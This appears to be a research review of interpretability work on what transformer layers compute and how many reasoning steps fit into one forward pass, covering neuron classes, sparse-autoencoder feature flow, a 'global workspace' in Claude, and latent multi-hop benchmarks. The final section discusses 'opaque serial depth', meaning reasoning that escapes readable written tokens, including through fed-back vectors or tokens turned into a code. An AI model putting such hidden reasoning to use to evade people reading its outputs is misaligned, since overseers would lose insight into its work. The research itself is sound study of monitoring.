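Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from six families. In all 12, the early-middle layers are dominated by conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen what they read if a condition holds. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the share of neurons that write in a direction they also read reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11, twice the share in the whole model. Fewer neurons do this in late layers, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

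The median cosine between w_in and w_out in each layer doesn't depend on the 0.5 cutoff that defines the classes. In all 12 models, this median is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, so the shift from strengthening to weakening is not a product of the cutoff.

The details vary more between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers have almost none, then the share rises again to about 25% in each of layers 11 to 17 of 32. The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons in the first layer. Of the models studied, the OLMo models have the clearest groups of conditional depletion neurons, which appear shortly after the peak in conditional enrichment. Across all layers, conditional enrichment neurons make up about 35% of neurons in OLMo-7B and 20–25% in Llama-3.2-3B.

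Older models without gated neurons may be organised differently. An earlier study of GPT-2 found depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. A study of OPT, a model family from Meta, found neurons in the early layers that detect a token and then suppress it, but it classified neurons by their activations, so these may not be depletion neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle neurons add related facts when the model reads a name, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland", and that depletion neurons later remove what isn't needed to predict the next token. They base this hypothesis on where the neurons occur and leave the ablation experiments that could test it to future work.

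### Where a learned feature first appears

A count of learned features across layers can include the same feature many times. Suppose a model computes a "Texas" feature in layer 6 that stays in the residual stream until layer 25. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on each of these layers would find it 20 times, although the model computed it once. Types whose features persist would therefore seem more common in late layers than types whose features quickly disappear.

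Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, trace features back to where they first appear. They used SAEs with about 16,000 features at three places in each layer of Gemma 2 2B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. For a feature with direction f in the stream after layer L, they calculated its best match at each place P it could have come from:

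s(P) = max over k of (f · d_k)

The d_k are the unit-length feature directions at P. If the best match is in the stream after layer L − 1, and the attention and MLP outputs contain nothing similar, the feature probably just passed through. If the MLP output contains a close match and the earlier stream doesn't, the MLP probably created the feature.

The team then checked which of these matches were active at the same time as the feature. In layers 0 to 5, the results were hard to interpret, and many features had no active match. The results were fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of features came only from the previous stream, and after layer 18 the share that came only from the MLP fell. Gemma 2 2B therefore seems to create fewer new features in roughly the last third of its 26 layers. The pattern in these layers also differed among web text, children's stories,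 Python code and mathematics.

To test whether the matches were causal, Laptev and colleagues removed a matched feature and checked whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match worked better overall than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. But for matches in the MLP or attention output, both worked about equally well, so the closest match isn't always the later feature's only source.

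### When the dictionary determines the count

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids some of this double counting by representing a repeated feature once. However, Maher and Dearstyne's results for Gemma 2 2B suggest that it can also place features too early. A layer profile made from attribution graphs may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model.

Layers are also hard to compare when their SAEs or transcoders differ in dictionary size, meaning the number of features each can learn. For example, an SAE at layer 5 might have 16,000 features, 800 of them about grammar, while one at layer 20 has a million, 20,000 of them about grammar. Layer 20 then has 25 times as many grammar features, but they make up 2% of its dictionary, compared with 5% at layer 5. Neither the counts nor the percentages can be compared reliably, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into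 narrower ones and may do this more for some types than for others.

Using the same size in every layer helps, but the training settings also affect the number of active features in each one. A transcoder limited to ten active features per layer will have about ten active in every layer, however much each layer does. This is why many features changed layers when Zhuo and colleagues removed that limit.

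Finding features that are easy to describe doesn't show that the model learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, it scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones.

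This is possible because text itself has regularities, which a random network can pass along. A token has the same embedding every time it occurs, so an SAE can learn a "Texas" feature even from a random network. When the team gave each token a new random embedding at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained networks from random ones with another measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while the features of the random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. This supports the common view that later layers have more abstract features. But high entropy alone doesn't prove abstraction, since features from the model with the changing random embeddings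 also had high entropy.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also study layers without dividing them into features. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. But changing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers often don't depend on each other's results.

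Combining these experiments with other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | What the layers would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and predictions fail without the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Work out meaning in context | Classifiers best distinguish the meanings of a word such as "bank", but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
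| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

This proposal influenced later work, including Gerstner and Schütze's explanation of their neuron classes. It is based on models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence for each stage comes from a different measurement, so the boundaries between stages depend partly on the measurement used. The stages also describe averages over a million tokens of mixed text, where perhaps few of the predictions need several steps.

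### Which of two subtasks comes first

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, looked directly for the order of steps. They wrote 15 two-step tasks and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, giving them five solved examples before each question. In one task, "fast" becomes "Slow", so the model has to find the antonym and then capitalise it. The examples never show the intermediate answer, "slow".

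To find the layers in which a model learns each step from the examples, the team blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the block starts very early, the model can't identify the task. If it starts somewhat later, the model may answer "slow", which means it has learned the antonym rule but not the capitalization. If it starts later still, the model answers "Slow". As the starting layer moves up, accuracy on the intermediate answer falls while accuracy on the final answer rises, and the two curves cross. The same method gave a similar result on TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions.

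But a model could learn a rule in one layer and apply it in another. Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the steps run. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital in lower case, the lens readout for the ordinary spelling peaked in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This is consistent with two steps in sequence, but a lens readout alone doesn't show that the model used the intermediate answer.

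In another experiment, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over 100 two-step prompts and patched the result into prompts for a single subtask, without examples. They scored the effect as

strength = (best patched accuracy − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

Over six tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.66, where 1 means that the patch helped as much as real examples. The formula takes the best layer for each subtask, so the score doesn't indicate which subtask came first. Finding an antonym, a capital or a first letter scored at least 0.88, whether it was the first step or the second, but selecting an item from a list, changing the case or translating into Spanish never scored above 0.49. The patch therefore seems to carry one of the two subtasks well and the other only in part.

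### The case for composition in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that abstract reasoning forms mainly in the middle layers. They mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K. At every token the model generated, they recorded the size of each attention head's output. For each pair of heads, they then estimated two kinds of information that carry over to the next token. Information available only from both heads together counts as composition, and information available from either head alone counts as preservation. The heads with the most composition relative to preservation were concentrated in the middle layers.

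This measure differs from composition in the usual sense, because the variation in two heads can be informative only when taken together, even if neither head reads the other's output. The scores also come from only ten questions. When Zhang and colleagues used the MLPs alone, the sharp middle region became a gradual rise towards the later-middle layers.

Other experiments in the paper are more convincing. The team wrote sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The model's representations of the two versions were more similar in the middle layers. In those layers, a classifier trained on one vocabulary also recognised the rule in the other more accurately, while the individual words became harder to decode.

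The team also tested composition in the usual sense. They subtracted what an earlier layer s had written from the input of a later layer l and measured how much layer l's output changed:

D(s, l) = ‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

Here u_l is what layer l normally adds to the stream, and ū_l is what it adds after the subtraction. Removing the output of middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. But the formula doesn't correct for the size of layer s's output, so a layer with a larger output could score higher for that reason alone. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell more when the composition-oriented heads were removed first than when random heads were removed, and it fell least when the preservation-oriented heads were removed first. The paper reports the same general patterns in five models.

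Lad and colleagues, by contrast, found that models can often do without a middle layer. The two results are compatible if the middle layers matter most for multi-step problems. Lad and colleagues measured predictions on ordinary text, where losing a layer that helps with arithmetic would hardly affect average performance.

Such specialisation can also develop outside the middle layers. Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small six-layer models on sequences from an artificial grammar and measured how differently each layer attends to tokens with different roles in the grammar. In models trained to predict the next token, specialisation was strongest in the first two layers. In models trained to fill in masked tokens, which can attend in both directions, it was strongest in the last. The location can therefore depend on which tokens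 a model can attend to and what it is trained to predict. However, these models are far simpler than language models, and Liu measured attention patterns rather than the steps of a computation.

### The workspace in Claude and in open models

The most detailed evidence for a middle band comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens. Anthropic's researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100. They found what they call a workspace between depths of about 38 and 92. In these layers, the model holds concepts that it could put into words and that many later components can read.

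Several measurements change near these boundaries. Below 38, the lens readouts look close to random. Inside the band, they concentrate on a few tokens, and the same concept often stays at the top from one text position to the next. Above 92, they mostly show the next token. The layers also form three blocks, and J-lens directions have similar geometry within each block.

All these measurements depend on the lens, so the lower boundary might just be where the lens starts to work. The team therefore ran a test that doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

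(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They raised α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the residual stream moved gradually from country B towards country A. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This change at layer 38 shows the model settling on one reading of a word, which isn't the same as chaining several steps.

Removing the strongest J-lens directions from layers in this band greatly reduced accuracy on two-step questions, to near zero in the most aggressive version of the experiment. It had much less effect on most predictions on ordinary text, and barely affected tasks such as classifying sentiment or extracting an answer from a passage. This supports the explanation for why middle layers look dispensable in some experiments and essential in others.

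The lens can also show the order of steps. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the readout at an earlier layer than "seven". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds such arithmetic results especially persuasive, partly because concept vectors made without the J-lens worked in the same bands of layers. It cautions that sampling only some layers may make the bands look more separate than they are. The reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but wasn't convinced by every detail of the workspace's properties.

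*J-space, open models* is a less formal replication by Elie, who isn't a specialist; an AI agent designed and ran much of the work. In Qwen3-1.7B, the J-lens directions again form three blocks, but the upper boundary may be in a different place. In all six open models tested, the effect of a small change to the stream on the next token dropped sharply at 60–70% of the depth. Elie puts the end of the middle band there, compared with 92% in Claude, though the two figures come from different measurements.

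The replication's results also depended on the choice of text. On passages of 128 tokens, a change in the middle band of the Qwen model had 56% as much effect after 96 tokens as after 12, which looked like lasting memory. On passages of 4,096 tokens, it had only 26% as much. On these longer passages, the effects of changes in the early layers lasted longest, followed by those in the middle band and then the last layers.

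Single concepts may not have one clear location either. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) measured how well each layer of 35 models separates texts by seven properties, including sentiment, negation and causation. The separation often peaked at several depths, so reporting only the best layer can hide earlier or later stages. However, Henry counts even very weak peaks, which makes several peaks easier to find. The second version of the paper retracts some claims in the first, and Henry's prediction that ablation would work best in the middle of such a region failed.

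### What recurs across methods

| Finding | Evidence | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The first layers work differently from the rest | Layer deletion, attention distances, lenses | Their neuron classes differ greatly between models |
| Middle layers hold intermediate results | Lenses, tests with new vocabularies, ablation | The boundaries differ, and small models can specialise elsewhere |
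| The last layers prepare the output | Lenses, neurons that promote or suppress tokens | The shift begins at different depths depending on the measure |
| Conditional enrichment comes before depletion | Weight cosines in 12 models | Only gated neurons, and no test of their function |
| New features become rarer in the last third | SAE matching in Gemma 2 2B | Depends on what the SAEs learn |

The first three findings are the best supported because they come from methods with different weaknesses. The order of the neuron classes holds across many models but depends on one way of classifying them. Exact boundaries, such as 38% and 92%, are the least likely to hold in another model.

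Most of these studies locate stages, features or neurons. The studies of two-step tasks come closest to locating programs, but they show the order of the steps without identifying the circuit that carries them out. A program can also extend over much of the model. In Wu and colleagues' 12-layer model for variable assignments, the main heads are spread from layer 6 to layer 11, so placing the program in "the middle layers" would hide the order of its steps.

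To count program types by layer, researchers would first have to agree on where one program ends and the next begins. They could then record the layer of each step and compare, for example, the depths of the first and second lookups. The neuron profiles can't replace this count, because a conditional enrichment neuron could be part of a lookup, a heuristic or a general procedure.

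## How many steps fit into one pass through the layers?

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and each runs once before the model produces a token. During that pass, a result can move to a later layer or a later position in the text, but never to an earlier layer. If "Texas" first appears in layer 20, neurons in layer 10 can't use it, even if those neurons connect Texas with Austin. Steps that depend on each other therefore have to fit into the layers in order, and a harder question doesn't get more layers. A longer text gives the model more positions to compute at in parallel, but no path through them crosses more than 34 layers.

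### Counting operations instead of layers

This doesn't mean that a 34-layer model can take exactly 34 steps, since each layer involves many smaller operations. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the elementary operations along the longest path from input to output, which avoids having to define a layer. Adding or multiplying two numbers counts as one operation, as does applying a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding four numbers takes two operations in a row, because a network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n operations in a row, rounded up.

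Their worked example is an MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 operations.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies ReLU (1), which takes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which takes 3.

The total is 9 operations for two hidden layers. For Gemma 3 4B, the same method gives at most 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T operations on a text of T tokens, so doubling the text's length raises the limit by only 10. At the model's maximum length, the limit is 6,206, or about 180 per layer. But many of these operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, which wouldn't normally be called steps of a program.

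Depth also means little without a limit on size. A lookup table can give the right output for every possible input after very few operations, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore only consider circuits of a reasonable size relative to the number of parameters. A language model can use the same shortcut on a small scale by memorising that Dallas goes with Austin, which replaces two steps with one lookup.

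### Eight hops in three rounds

A model can also shorten a chain without memorising the answer. Suppose a text contains the assignments b = a, c = b, d = c and so on up to i = h, and the model has to trace i back to a. That is eight hops. Following them one at a time would take eight rounds of attention, but every position can work on its own part of the chain at the same time:

| | i is known to equal | e is known to equal | Hops covered |
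|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | h | d | 1 |
| After round 1 | g | c | 2 |
| After round 2 | e | a | 4 |
| After round 3 | a | a | 8 |

In round 1, the position for i reads from the position for h that h equals g. In round 2, it reads from the position for g, which now holds the result that g equals e. In round 3, it reads from the position for e that e equals a. Each round joins two known stretches of the chain, which doubles the number of hops covered, so ten rounds would cover 1,024. Computer scientists call this pointer doubling.

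Each round needs at least one layer, because its attention depends on the previous round's results. The method also makes every position do work that may be useless, including positions on distractor chains. Trained models don't necessarily use this method. For example, Wu and colleagues' variable-assignment model seems to have taken its hops one at a time.

Doubling works here because the prompt contains every link from the start. In the Dallas question, the link from Texas to Austin is in the weights, and the model can't look it up until it has "Texas". To join the two links in advance, it would have to store a direct connection for each city, which again is memorisation. So doubling can help much more with chains in the prompt than with chains of recalled facts.

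### What the theorems assume

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that a single attention layer can't reliably compose two functions if they are large enough. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of every person in a large family and asks for someone's maternal grandmother. The position that produces the answer can receive only a limited amount of information, which depends on the number of heads, their size and their numerical precision. With one layer, that position has to collect the information before the person's mother has been identified, so it can't select the entry that lists the grandmother. The proof doesn't apply to a model with more layers, which can find the mother first.

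In 2024, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that a transformer can follow k hops through a text with a number of layers proportional to log k. They also showed that substantially fewer layers aren't enough if the model isn't too wide compared with the length of the text and if an unproved but widely believed conjecture about parallel computing is true.

In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can recognise any regular language (for example, by tracking a state that changes with each symbol) if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Such transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either for texts of every length.

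Solving a problem at every length is a strong condition. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so these results don't rule out that a 34-layer model could solve such problems on any text it meets in practice. They also concern only whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Some problems seem impossible to shorten in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. An ordinary computer can do this in reasonable time, but no circuit of logarithmic depth can if widely believed conjectures are true.

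### Middle answers that arrive too late

For recalled facts, it also matters which layers hold them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how open models answer two-step questions. The models usually found the middle answer in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. One possible reason for their failures was that the model found the middle answer only after the layers that held the second fact.

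To test this, the team copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue from there, so the vector went through the layers in between a second time. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This measure is generous because it counts a question as fixed if any of many combinations works. Still, the result shows that the models often had both facts and needed only another pass through those layers to combine them.

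*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related failure in models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on made-up facts so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two made-up facts in one pass but could combine a made-up fact with a real one. The number of layers can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases. Perhaps fine-tuning stores new facts in a narrow range of layers, while facts that occur throughout pretraining are available at more depths, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

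### What deeper models do with their extra layers

Adding layers may not help when middle answers arrive too late. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts studied the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half of the models contributed much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half, and skipping them had much less effect on later computation. The researchers found no evidence that the models used more of their depth to combine intermediate results on questions with more hops.

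They also trained linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 20 corresponded roughly to layer 20 of 40. This suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If it had used the extra layers for further steps, its last layers would probably have had no good match in the shallow model.

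Zhang and colleagues give a somewhat more favourable picture of the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, these layers wrote more in new or opposing directions, while the outer layers tended to reinforce directions already in the residual stream. If long chains of steps rarely help to predict the next token, training on ordinary text may do little to make a model use more of its depth.

### Training a model to take one step per layer

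Even when a task calls for several steps, a transformer may learn to solve it in fewer. One experimenter tried to get small transformers to compute one step per layer and found it surprisingly hard. The first task was a chain of sign changes, such as a = +1, b = −a, e = +b. The model quickly learned to solve it by counting the minus signs, which takes only one layer.

The next task used the six ways of rotating or flipping an equilateral triangle so that it covers itself. The model had to combine six of these moves. Their order matters, so counting them doesn't work. A step-by-step method needs a table with 6 × 6 = 36 entries for each step, while memorising every sequence needs 6⁶ = 46,656 entries.

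Standard eight-layer transformers never learned the step-by-step method when training scored their predictions of every token. They sometimes learned part of it when training scored only the final answer and gave more weight to longer sequences. A model that had learned it kept it when training went back to scoring every token. Models that used the same weights in every layer learned the method more easily, but they also failed if training scored every token from the start. The results depended on the random seed throughout.

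In the best standard model, the logit lens showed the partial results in order, at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Erasing the layer where a partial result should appear destroyed the model's accuracy, but erasing later layers did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the model used most of these results in sequence, though it seems to have merged some of the steps.

A model trained on every token showed no partial results and began to reach the answer by layer 3. The experimenter concluded that it had memorised the table. But the model could instead have combined neighbouring pairs of moves and then combined the results, since the moves can be grouped in any way if their order is kept. Six moves would become three, then two, then one, in three rounds. The lens test covered only partial results that build up from left to right, so it would have missed this.

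### Recalling several facts without writing anything down

The most detailed tests of multi-hop reasoning in 2026 are in Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The models had to answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning in a chain of thought. A typical two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers and facts that seldom occur together, so that guessing or memorising the combination would rarely work.

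| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Gemini are less certain, because Google doesn't let users switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

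Two other experiments suggest that the number of layers doesn't limit these scores. In one, Greenblatt put a table for each hop into the prompt, so the model only had to match entries, not recall them. With the question and tables repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model evidently has enough layers to connect four links when they are in the text. Doubling is possible in that case, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model used it.

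The other experiment added the numbers 1 to 300 after the question as filler. Gemini's score rose from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three, and the scores in the table are the ones with filler. The model doesn't generate the filler, so the numbers can't carry a result from the late layers back to the early ones, and the longest path still crosses the same number of layers. But the filler adds hundreds of positions for parallel work. Some of the gain might come from the changed prompt, which states that the model has extra space to process the problem. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as the filler.

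Serial steps are still harder than parallel ones. Greenblatt asked models for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium (92) and the age at which Euler died (76). Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. However, the advantage of parallel recall was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, and models also struggled to add up many facts.

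These models were current in January 2026. Given the progress Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2, today's best models would probably score higher.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the trend differently, by how long people need for the tasks that models can solve without written reasoning. This time doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject, or grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 a year. An earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning was that it doubled every 182 days, or grew by a factor of 4 a year. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning. Some of its test questions require only recall, so the results are an imperfect measure of reasoning.

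Average trends can hide unexpected failures on particular tasks. For example, a reader of the study's LessWrong version reported that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, couldn't reliably count down while replacing multiples of 7 with another word, even with numbers below 100.

### Running the layers again on a written result

Each token a model writes enters the next pass at the first layer, so a result from the last layer can reach the early layers as a token. If the model writes "Texas" before it answers the Dallas question, the neurons in layer 10 that connect Texas with Austin can then use it. In a 34-layer model, a hundred written tokens allow a path through up to 3,400 layers.

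Results from the last layers can return to the first layer only through the generated token, which carries at most about 16 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Later positions can also read the vectors at earlier positions through attention, but this moves information only from lower layers to higher ones. Anything else the last layers computed is lost unless the model writes it down or computes it again.

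*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) shows how far a shallow model can get this way. Yin and Wang trained small transformers on fragments of chains, with unrelated letters mixed in. One fragment might show that B is always A + 1, and another that C is always B + 2. At test time, the models had to write out a whole chain, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103, which they had never seen complete in training.

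With no examples in the prompt, the models nearly always got the order of the letters wrong, although they could calculate the next value when given the correct chain so far. Their accuracy rose sharply when the prompt included one or more examples of complete chains with other numbers. It also rose markedly once the training fragments were at least 30% as long as the test chains, such as 3 letters for a chain of 10.

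This ability appeared only in models with at least two layers and two heads. A one-layer model couldn't copy the order of letters from the examples, a task that induction heads perform. The two-layer minimum is therefore the depth needed to write the next link, and it doesn't measure how many links fit into one pass. Yin and Wang's main models had three layers and worked on chains of up to 15 letters, because they ran a new pass for each link.

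Some newer designs return results to the early layers without turning them into words. In one proposal, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input. The vector preserves far more information than a token, but people can no longer read the intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define "opaque serial depth" as the longest path that doesn't cross an interpretable point such as a written token. In a standard transformer, this path ends after one pass, but it continues through all the passes if the model feeds back vectors that nobody can interpret.

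*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets rules for which points count as readable. The model must have learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output at such a point, nobody may have added new kinds of output such as vectors, and training must not have turned the tokens into a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to follow. The measure therefore gives an upper bound on the serial work a model can do between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that a reader can understand that work from the tokens.

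By this measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly and mostly follows their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose about sixfold between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unless Gemini is far deeper than these other models, most of that gain must come from better use of the layers, such as making facts available at the depth where a chain uses them.
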